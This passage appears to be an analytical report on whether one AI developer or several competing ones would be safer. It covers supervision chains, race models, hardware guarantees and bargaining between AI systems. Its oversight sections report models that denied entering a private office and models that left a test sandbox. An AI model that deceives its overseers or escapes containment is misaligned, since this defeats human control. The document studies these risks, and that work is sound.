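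Whether intermediate models help depends on the overseer's initial advantage and the number of steps. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage when both models are equally capable, perhaps because the task favours the side that checks, and loses one point of advantage for each point of capability gap. Overseeing a model across a gap of 400 in one step then succeeds 50% of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100, the overall chance falls to 52% because more steps can fail. If the overseer has no initial advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%. These figures treat the steps as independent, which is a generous assumption if the same developer trained every model in the chain.

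A single developer has an advantage because it can train intermediate models of whatever strength the chain needs, while rivals would have to give one another access to their systems. But the ranking of Anthropic's current models changes with the task. Opus 5.5 is 15 Elo points above Fable 5.2 on one test of knowledge work, but far behind it at scientific research and robot control. Opus might therefore supervise Fable quite well on office work but poorly on laboratory work.

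Lower capability alone may not make a model a reliable overseer. Bhamidipaty and colleagues put five Claude models through six everyday scenarios, first in written questions and then while controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing. With the robot, Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. An overseer that relied on Fable's account would have missed the entry. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the rates do not describe ordinary use, and many of the failures came from models misunderstanding their surroundings. Still, the results suggest that a model that does well on a written test of trustworthiness may not be trustworthy in the situations where an overseer is needed.

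Supervision matters less if the stronger system rarely tries to break the rules, and newer Anthropic models have done so less often in tests. Anthropic placed its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment, where most tasks were impossible without leaving it. Mythos 5 left the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, Help Net Security reported. Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%. One developer thus brought two of its models to almost the same low rate within about five months. Some of the decline might have occurred because the newer models are more likely to suspect they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 is also better at covert action than earlier models, thezvi notes, though Anthropic judged the increase too small to undermine its case that the risk is low.

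### The balance that competition has produced

The leading systems are often very close in capability, though competing companies have not tried to keep them level. In the October standings, there was a tie for first place, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Fable 5.1. Mantell and Stewart describe this as the closest Gemini had been to the frontier since February. Fable 5.2 then moved ahead on many tests. The table gives Anthropic's figures for the seven percentage-scored tests on which it lists all four models.

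| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (FrontierCode) | 49.1% | 45.5% | 42.8% | 41.1% |
| Coding (FrontierSWE) | 69.9% | 62.3% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| Business workflows | 51.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Scientific research | 74.6% | 58.7% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| Computer use | 89.3% | 87.2% | 79.5% | 81.5% |
| Knowledge work | 66.1% | 61.2% | 52.0% | 61.8% |
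| Reading charts | 73.4% | 64.4% | 71.0% | 72.5% |

On five of the seven tests, at least one rival's model beat Opus 5.5. So Anthropic's strongest general release was usually closer in capability to another company's model than to the next level of Anthropic's own range. Anthropic chose the tests, and the comparison leaves out OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which might narrow the gap further. A single developer might be able to match its systems as closely, since Anthropic was not trying to make Opus and Fable equal, but it would have to make an effort to achieve what competition already provides.

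The gap to open-weight models is larger. These are models whose parameters anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days they took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. Other measures give somewhat longer lags:

- Mozilla estimated 4.4 months in September, using the length of task that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
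- For cyber capabilities, the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported this result.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index.

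Mozilla also estimated that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That seems optimistic, given METR's finding that progress inside Anthropic has sped up. Many people also cannot run the models they can download. Tom's Hardware notes that the best open model that fits on one server is 10 index points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor is 23 points below.

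In the timing model, a lag of 93 days would be harmless only if an attack took at least that long to prepare. The leading companies are closer together than this, but public scores may understate the gap between them. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models, which finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. According to thezvi, the 5.2 release is a variant of the second model, so Anthropic already had its successor when customers received it on 9 November. An unreleased system can therefore have a head start that public scores don't show. A single developer would at least know about all its unreleased systems, while competing developers each know only about their own.

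### Keeping separate developers level

Competition can also end with one company far ahead, so some researchers have proposed ways to preserve a balance deliberately, such as requiring the leader to share access to its models. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests that if a single project built the most capable models, many companies could be allowed to fine-tune them (train them further for particular uses) and compete to sell access. This would spread the benefits of one developer's work among several companies, but it would not make them independent developers, since they would all start from the same model and the project could keep its best systems to itself. Forethought also points out that this access would depend on policy. A company that competes for customers must sell good products to survive, whereas a project without rivals could withdraw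 access later.

Hardware might make such promises harder to break. Petrie and colleagues propose to seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which monitors everything that enters or leaves. It could confirm, for example, that a developer had used less than an agreed amount of compute to train a model, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. It could also enforce rules, and would stop the AI chip from working if the owner failed to install a required update, perhaps every three months. Depending on the agreement, either the chip's owner or a large group of states could change the rules.

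In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss what they call balance of power guarantees. They write about rival states, but several of their options would also work for companies. The simplest is a limit on model size, training data or compute. Aarne and Petrie consider this relatively feasible but warn that better algorithms would keep raising what developers could achieve within the limit. A state with more chips could also use them to run AI researchers that improve its algorithms faster. Limiting the total computing power in data centres would weaken this feedback loop and would require only reliable chip tracking.

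A limit on measured capability would be more direct, but it would require tests that a determined developer could not fool, and these do not yet exist. Two states with equally capable models would also still be unequal if one had enough chips to run many more copies.

A stricter form of sharing than Forethought's could use chips that won't run a new model without proof that specified rivals have received it. Aarne and Petrie think this would be hard to arrange without a trusted third party to hold the model, so they expect sharing to rely mostly on ordinary agreements, perhaps with payment at a market price. The hardware would let the rival use the model privately and prevent the leader from taking it back. It would also prevent the rival from copying the model's parameters or removing its safeguards.

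This protection would have to be extremely good, since Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that one compromised device might be enough to extract a model. Among other checks, they propose examining a random 0.1% of finished devices in detail. That would give a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices but only a 0.1% chance of detecting a single one, which other layers of security would have to catch.

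Another option is a mutual veto, under which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI hardware. Aarne and Petrie do not expect anyone to use it regularly. It is meant to give the blocs that are behind enough leverage to make the leader slow down or share. They also mention merging all frontier AI work into one international project, and freezing military forces at about their current size. A freeze might fail if AI brought military advantages that needed no new equipment, such as better strategy or cyberattacks.

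Even if AI capabilities were equal, the balance of power could shift in other ways, and the leader has little reason to agree to equality. Aarne and Petrie call guarantees of a balance of power a big ask, because most of them require a state to give up a very large technological advantage. A leader would much prefer to promise only that its AI will not threaten others' security, for instance by undermining their nuclear deterrents. But rivals who accepted this might be too far behind to catch up by the time an unforeseen technology threatened their security, so they have reason to demand an actual balance of power early, while they can still bargain.

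A single developer could share models among its own teams without a treaty and slow one of its systems down without a veto, but it would have trouble convincing anyone else that it was keeping its systems equally capable. The same chips could help if an outside group had to approve any change to the rules. At least until capability tests improve, the rules could reliably limit only inputs such as compute, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that compute is a poor guide to how fast capability grows.

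## A race model of competition and safety

Competing developers face race dynamics, the pressure to spend less on safety in order to finish first. A single developer without rivals would avoid this. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to show what makes the pressure stronger or weaker.

### The game

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is

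c − s,

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 0.1, a small cut in safety outweighs any possible difference in skill. If µ is 10, skill usually decides the race.

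A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. With e at 0, a team does not care who succeeds. With e at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume the same enmity between all teams and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. They do this under three conditions:

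- No information: no team knows any team's capability, including its own.
- Private information: each team knows only its own capability.
- Public information: every team knows every capability.

Armstrong and colleagues thought the first condition was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

### Why a team gives up safety

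With no information, all n teams choose the same safety level s. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

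s = µ / (en),

and teams choose total safety if this comes to 1 or more. An extra team leaves the gain unchanged but reduces the cost, because each team is less likely to be the one whose AI causes the disaster.

With private information, a team of capability x chooses

s(x) = x / (e(n − 1) + 1),

again up to a limit of 1. The most capable team always wins, and it takes large risks only if its own capability is low.

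With public information, only the best two teams matter. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. The second team's expected payoff would be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. It has no reason to overtake as long as se is no more than Δ, so the leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without being overtaken. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

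### Two teams and five teams

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall chance of disaster. With no information it is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With private information, writing K for e(n − 1) + 1, it is

1 − nµ / ((n + 1)K) if µ is less than K, and Kⁿ / ((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

With public information it is

1 − µ / (e(n + 1)),

plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)µⁿ) if µ is greater than e.

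If enmity is 1 and µ is 2, two teams with no information choose total safety, since 2/2 = 1, while five teams choose a safety level of 2/5 and have a 60% chance of disaster. With private information, K is 2 for two teams, so the risk is 4/(3 × 4), or 33%. For five teams, K is 5 and the risk is 1 − 10/(6 × 5), or 67%. The table adds the public-information case and three other settings, all calculated from the same formulas.

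| Enmity | µ | No information: 2 teams | 5 teams | Private: 2 teams | 5 teams | Public: 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 60% | 33% | 67% | 42% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 20% | 19% | 44% | 23% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 80% | 78% | 86% | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | 8 | 0% | 0% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 12% | 27% |

More teams usually mean more danger. With public information, this is because the best team's average lead over the second is µ/(n + 1), which shrinks as teams join. More teams reduce the danger when information is private and skill matters a great deal, as in the last row. In that case, the winner takes risks only if it is unskilled, which is less likely with five teams than with two because every team would have to be unskilled.

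More information can also raise the risk, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. The teams are safest when they know nothing. Public information is sometimes safer than private information, as in the third row, where both skill and enmity are low. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity, for instance through joint projects or shared discoveries, and encouraging groups to merge.

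### What follows for one team

A team with no rivals wins whatever it does. Its expected payoff is s, so it chooses total safety and a disaster never happens. (The formulas above apply only to two or more teams.) This is the strongest result in favour of a single developer, but it depends on generous assumptions. Total safety has to be possible, and the team has to know how to achieve it. Precautions have no drawback except lost speed relative to rivals, so the team has no extra bills and no investors who want results sooner. The team also has to regard a disaster as a complete loss for itself.

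The single developer must also act as one team, since n is the number of teams, not companies. A company that set two of its teams to compete for the next release would still have a race, probably with less enmity, but that may not be enough to make it safe. With two teams, an enmity of 0.01 and a µ of 0.5, the formulas give a risk of zero with no information, 2% with public information and 67% with private information. In the private case, a careful team is likely to lose to a less capable and more reckless one, so it cuts corners to avoid losing, even though it cares little who wins. Employing both teams would not solve this by itself, but the developer could solve it by imposing the same safety rules on both or making them show each other their work.

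A merged developer might still have a foreign rival. If three companies merge and one foreign team remains, the number of teams falls from four to two. With no information, the risk depends only on µ and en, the product of enmity and the number of teams. If enmity doubled from 0.5 to 1 at the same time, en would stay at 2 and the merger would not reduce the risk.

### Models in which developers can respond

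In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once and cannot react to the others. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and decide when to permanently stop advancing their technology. Each firm's profit rises as its own technology advances and falls as its rival's does. Pushing the most advanced technology further risks a disaster that ends all profits.

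Even a monopolist takes some risk in this model. It keeps developing its AI as long as the percentage increase in its future profits exceeds the added risk of a disaster that would end them. For example, it would continue for another month if doing so raised all its future profits by 3% and carried a 2% risk of ending them. It considers only its own lost profits, although a disaster could do far more harm to everyone else.

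Two rivals always go at least as far as the monopolist would. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and both know the other is rational, they may not go much further. One firm can stop, knowing that its rival will see this and then have good reason to stop too. If a rival's progress doesn't change the proportional gain from a firm's own progress, the two firms stop exactly where the monopolist would. But when firms learn of a stop only after a long delay, both may race until disaster is certain. In a simpler version of the model, low trust in the rival's rationality always leads to this outcome.

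Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allow firms to slow down and speed up again. A safety threshold rises at a rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm is above it. Profit rises at rate α with a firm's own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Let λ be a summary measure of the risk from racing. For firms that start level at the threshold:

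- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), they cannot keep to the safe pace.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and the safe pace are stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, the safe pace is stable and permanent racing is not.

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. So rivals can restrain themselves without merging if the danger they share is great enough, though in the middle range they may still race because each expects the other to. Hiding new models makes restraint harder, since a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Seeing a rival's behaviour promptly helps when both can respond, whereas in the earlier result, knowing a rival's capability encouraged risk when each team chose only once.

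A balance of capability between rivals can also reduce the danger. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modeled two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly capable, it will gamble on an unsafe version, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If they are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is far behind, it waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence from human players, who chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. A laboratory game is very different from a company with billions at stake, but the finding suggests that a large capability gap can lead the trailing developer, as well as the leader, to create danger.

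### How much one owner might gain

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts illustrative numbers on the gain from coordination. N labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and compete for a commercial prize. Delay gives each lab more time for safety research. A lab accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the total hazard, the monthly risks of catastrophe added together, by at least

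Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the chance of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, this comes to about 8.3%. With one lab it is 0.25%. The single lab is more patient because it bears all the risk it creates and has no rival to take the prize from.

In Gan's main scenario, three labs take 18 months to get from automating engineering work to surpassing human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen this period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6%. A single owner of all three labs would choose this slower pace too if it had to run them at equal speed, so the gains come from having fewer developers, not fewer systems. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two competing labs and 81%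 with four or five.

The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If competing labs instead have a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule reduces it to about 4%. The ideal pace is also hard to believe, since labs would use only 0.06% of their computing power to make AI more capable. The labs in Gan's model gain nothing from serving customers along the way, and a business that earned money from them might be much less patient. Still, the common rule leaves some risk under either assumption, whereas a single team in the 2013 model is perfectly safe.

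Gan also describes a way to reach the slower pace without a single owner. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk of its own research. In practice, labs publish late and keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals could use whatever they publish.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that merging companies improves welfare in some environments but not all. It also finds a critical number of firms above which every firm races, even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

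### Whether competition can reward safety

In all these models, safety slows a developer down or uses resources it could spend on speed. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that safety can also help a company compete, and calls this a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt safety methods that one company publishes, and published risk analyses help the public judge the industry. Talented people prefer responsible employers, so other employers copy those employers' practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

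Competitors also have a commercial reason to look for faults in one another's systems and publicise them. A single developer could publish its research and invite outside inspectors, but it would have no rivals to expose its mistakes, and a researcher who disliked its practices could not take the same job elsewhere.

The 2013 model can include such a reward. If each unit of safety still slows a team by one unit but gains back half a unit through better staff and more customers, the team's score becomes c − 0.5s, and the safety level with no information doubles to 2µ/(en). For five teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. If safety sped teams up more than it slowed them down, competition would favour the safest team.

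It is much less certain that the actual reward is that large. Amodei's evidence comes mostly from Anthropic, the company he runs, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that job candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The American security think tank CNAS (2026) argues that customers may demand more or less safety depending on how a company makes its money. Customers also have little reason to pay for protection against harm to other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this as a market failure and warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence yet of how well these work in the long run.

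Even a successful race to the top might not slow development. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, but the labs respond by racing faster. Amodei acknowledges that a company can do more to raise other companies' safety standards when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the field. thezvi objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race on capabilities as well as safety, and that the standard it sets is not nearly safe enough.

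The advantage of being first may be smaller than race models assume. According to an argument published by Lawfare, AI competition has no finish line, rivals quickly copy new knowledge, and AI products have few of the network effects that keep a first mover dominant. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may even prefer to let its rivals go first so that it can learn from their experiments. The paper also finds that firms are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are more alike, so similar systems could make a race between developers worse.

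### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment and was not responding to any particular incident. Amodei called six weeks substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

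A developer with close rivals can therefore slow down, at least briefly. This is compatible with the public-information case, in which a leader can put more into safety when its lead is larger. The six-week delay probably has very little effect on the wider field. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic has postponed one training run and not its other research.

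The choice of which activity to slow down therefore matters as much as the length of the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland estimates that maintaining this wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

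Gan's model can be used to roughly estimate the effect of a far stricter policy that only one developer follows. If one of the three labs slowed permanently to the ideal pace, the other two would cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction from a rule that applied to all three. A single owner of all three labs could get the full reduction by ordering each of them to slow to that pace.

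It is not yet known whether Anthropic's actual rivals will respond, but there is some willingness in principle. Fudenberg and Koh recall in *Racing to Ruin* that when asked in January 2026, both Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind favoured a pause if every competitor joined. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone and asks the US government to help develop ways of slowing the whole field.

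Rivals can't easily respond to a delay they can't check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The delay was not entirely new, since Anthropic had told prospective investors in October that it had put off a training run by more than a month. It also warned them that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, but Anthropic was joining major stock indexes that day and index funds had to buy the shares anyway, so the rise isn't clear evidence that investors rewarded caution.

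A single developer would know whether its own teams had stopped, but it would still have to consider foreign competitors. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. On that view, even a single American developer would probably need an international agreement to slow down for long enough.

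## A joint system or several compatible ones

A slower race would give developers more time to make each system safe, but two safe systems can still fight. The timing model assumed that powerful AI systems could not avoid conflict by bargaining. Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* explains why bargaining might fail even between systems that do what their developers want, and asks whether rival developers should make their systems compatible or build one system together.

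### How aligned systems can end up in conflict

A bargaining failure is an outcome that is worse for all parties than an agreement they could have made. Torges's example is the Cuban Missile Crisis. The American and Soviet governments both regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe, and each would probably have preferred complete surrender to it, yet they came close to nuclear war. Torges doubts that greater intelligence on both sides would have guaranteed peace.

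One difficulty is that several agreements may be acceptable, with each side preferring a different one. Game theorists illustrate this with Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people want to attend a concert together but disagree about which. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, use a version with these payoffs, the first player's listed first:

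| | Second player chooses Bach | Second player chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First player chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither concert is obviously the fair choice. Bach gives the higher total, 5 instead of 4, but Stravinsky gives the worse-off player 2 instead of 1. Tossing a coin gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which is the best option by another common standard for dividing gains, maximising the product of the payoffs. If one developer trains its system to maximise the total and another trains its system to protect the worse-off player, both rules are reasonable, but the systems choose different concerts and get nothing. The problem is easier when the payoffs are symmetric, such as 3 and 2 for Bach and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky. A coin toss then gives each player 2.5 on average and is the recommended choice under every impartial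 rule.

The uneven game also has a Nash equilibrium in which both players choose at random. The first player picks Bach two-thirds of the time, and the second picks it one-third of the time. They end up at different concerts 56% of the time, and their average payoffs are 1.33 and 0.67. Each would do better if they both went to the concert the other prefers.

A system might still refuse to give in. Torges imagines two systems dividing territory, where the first makes a single offer and war follows if the second rejects it. The second may be committed to rejecting unfair offers, because a system that accepts anything is easy to exploit. It could have acquired this commitment by competing with other systems in training or by imitating people, or its developer might have built it in to gain an advantage. In many real disputes the parties could fight a little and then negotiate again, but very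 destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments might rule that out.

Systems can also start from different beliefs about whether a threat is real. Suppose system A threatens war unless system B gives up something worth 10 to B, and B would lose 50 in a war. B should give in if it thinks the threat is more than 20% likely to be real. A would carry out its threat, and it expects B to put the chance of that at 60%. But B's training has led it to put the chance at 10%, so it refuses, and they fight a war that neither wanted. Torges points out that such beliefs could depend on incidental features of training, or even on the random numbers from which training starts. Experience might not correct them, because many theories about another system can fit the same behaviour.

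More capable systems could try to agree on a common rule before they bargain. But each rule favours one side, so choosing a rule is another bargaining problem. Torges thinks many systems might be reasonable enough to settle this by argument, though training won't necessarily make them that reasonable.

### Separate training and mismatched rules

A system that fails to reach agreements during training usually earns less reward, so it learns to agree with the kinds of systems it meets in training. Separately trained systems may have learned different habits. Torges compares this with the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers by Western university students usually ranged from 42% to 48%, while across fifteen small-scale societies they ranged from 25% to 57%. People also tend to cooperate less with members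 of other cultures, although distrust of strangers could explain this just as well.

Stastny and colleagues tested the idea with small learning programs. They trained the programs in pairs, using an algorithm that accounts for how the other player will learn, and then matched programs from different training runs. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome, the new pairs cooperated. In the repeated version of the uneven concert game, the new pairs could fail to coordinate, because chance differences in training had led some runs to settle on Bach and others on Stravinsky, even though they all used the same algorithm.

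Another experiment used a game in which two players collect coins on a grid. One coin gives a reward only if both players step on it together, and one of them gets more than the other. The total reward is highest if they always take the shared coin. A rule that also penalises inequality lets the disadvantaged player sometimes take a coin of its own. The programs cooperated according to their own rule and punished a player that seemed to be cheating. In the table, 0 means cooperation failed and 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the rules.

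| One player's rule | Other player: highest total | Other player: less inequality | Other player: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A mismatch was disastrous only when the disadvantaged player was the one that cared about inequality. This is probably because that player took coins of its own, and the other player mistook this for cheating and punished it. With the rules swapped, the disadvantaged player would not have sought anything extra.

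When the player that wanted the highest total became willing to accept either rule, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.91, recovering most of the loss. But a flexible player ends up following a stubborn player's rule, so each developer would prefer the other to be flexible.

These programs were far simpler than language models, but language models can have similar trouble. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, fine-tuned two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on different driving rules. One learned to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and the other by moving left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. Neither model gained anything from its own rule, so this was a failure to coordinate rather than a failed bargain. The result shows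 that systems built from the same developer's model can still be incompatible.

Hammond and colleagues also describe a test of how well 15 language models shared fish stocks and pasture and limited pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the shared resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Hammond and colleagues expect simple coordination to improve as models do, but warn that conflict between systems with different goals could get worse. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for managing groups of AI agents as still a subject of research.

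### What rival developers could agree on

Torges thinks developers are better placed to solve this problem than the systems they will build, partly because developers know less. A developer that can't tell which bargaining rule would favour it has little reason to insist on one, but it can easily see that a war between AI systems would be terrible. People also usually care more about avoiding a disaster than about getting the best possible deal.

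Developers could make their systems compatible by agreeing on some features of training, such as the rewards, the practice environments or the instructions for people who rate the systems' behaviour. They might all adopt a bargaining module from an outside supplier. Or they could build one joint system, through a shared project or a full merger.

Both remedies require the developers to bargain, and Torges models this as another game of Bach or Stravinsky. If one developer chooses first and the other can see its choice, the second does best to match it. If they choose at about the same time, as they might in a close race, their choices may not match. Repeated releases give each developer a reason to hold out, hoping the other will give way next time. Agreement is therefore most likely when one developer is far ahead, but that developer might be able to dominate the others anyway.

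Torges prefers the joint system. If every developer takes part, no separate AI systems remain to bargain with each other, and the developers no longer race each other. The agreement would also be harder to abandon. However, the partners would have to decide whose goals the system should serve when they disagree, and pooling their resources might speed up AI development. Torges compares the remedies mainly as ways of preventing conflict, and leaves out the disadvantage that a joint system has no equal to restrain it if it goes wrong.

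Torges nevertheless sees weak reasons to expect developers to choose compatible systems, because of transaction costs, the costs of making and keeping an agreement. Finding partners would be easy in both cases, since there are few leading developers and they know one another, and negotiation could be difficult in both. The two options differ mainly in governance and enforcement. With compatible systems, once everyone has adopted a common rule, nobody gains by departing from it, much as no driver gains by switching to the other side of the road. A joint system needs managers who can make formerly separate teams work together, which quickly gets harder as more developers join.

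The driving comparison holds for an agreement on one fixed rule but is weaker for an agreement to build flexible systems, because a developer could benefit from secretly making its own system stubborn. Such an agreement would need inspections, which would reduce the cost advantage of compatible systems.

There is also more precedent for compatible systems than for a joint one. Torges knew of no case of organisations merging to solve this kind of coordination problem, whereas industries often agree on technical standards. Partners in projects such as CERN and the International Space Station worked together mainly to share costs and expertise. Still, Torges would be surprised if transaction costs prevented a merger between a few private developers that fully appreciated the danger. National projects would probably be much more reluctant to merge.

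### One developer with several systems

Torges does not discuss the option of a single developer training several separate systems to be compatible with each other. That option would keep some of the advantages of a joint system while still allowing a balance between the systems.

| | Compatible systems from rivals | One joint system | Several systems from one developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict between systems | Possible if their rules don't match | None | Possible, but one developer can set the rules and test for mismatches |
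| Race between developers | Continues | Ends if all take part | Ends if no other developer remains |
| Enforcement | Cheap for a fixed rule, harder for flexibility | Requires shared management | Internal orders |
| Cost of agreement | Probably lower | Probably higher | None for an existing single developer, high if it has to be created by merger |
| Balance between systems | Possible | None | Possible |

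A single developer could remove the conflict of interest between its systems by giving them identical goals. Torges notes that alignment is enough to prevent bargaining failure if two systems have identical goals and both know it. They would then only have to coordinate, which Hammond and colleagues consider fairly easy when systems can communicate, since one can announce its plan and the others can follow. But systems with identical goals have less reason to restrain one another.

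The developer might do better to give its systems somewhat different goals but the same rule for settling disputes. The coin game gives a rough idea of the benefit. Separately trained players scored 0.82 when both wanted the highest total and 0.95 when both disliked inequality, while the two mismatched pairs averaged 0.52. One program controlling both players could in principle score 1, so sharing a rule achieved between about 60% and 90% of the possible improvement over the mismatched pairs. Rival developers that agreed on the same rule could expect the same scores, so the single developer's advantage is that it can impose a rule without negotiating.

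Imposing a rule does not ensure that the systems learn it. In the uneven concert game, some of Stastny and colleagues' programs were supposed to maximise the total but learned the more equal outcome, and the researchers discarded them. A single developer could also test its systems in pairs and retrain those that clash, though it would find clashes only in the situations it thought to test. The tests would have to include older systems still in use, because a new system may be compatible with its own generation but not with an earlier one.

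Torges suggests a similar requirement for rival developers, that every new system pass tests with existing ones. This could make the race worse, since the first developer to release a system would effectively set the rule for everyone else. A single developer would avoid that problem.

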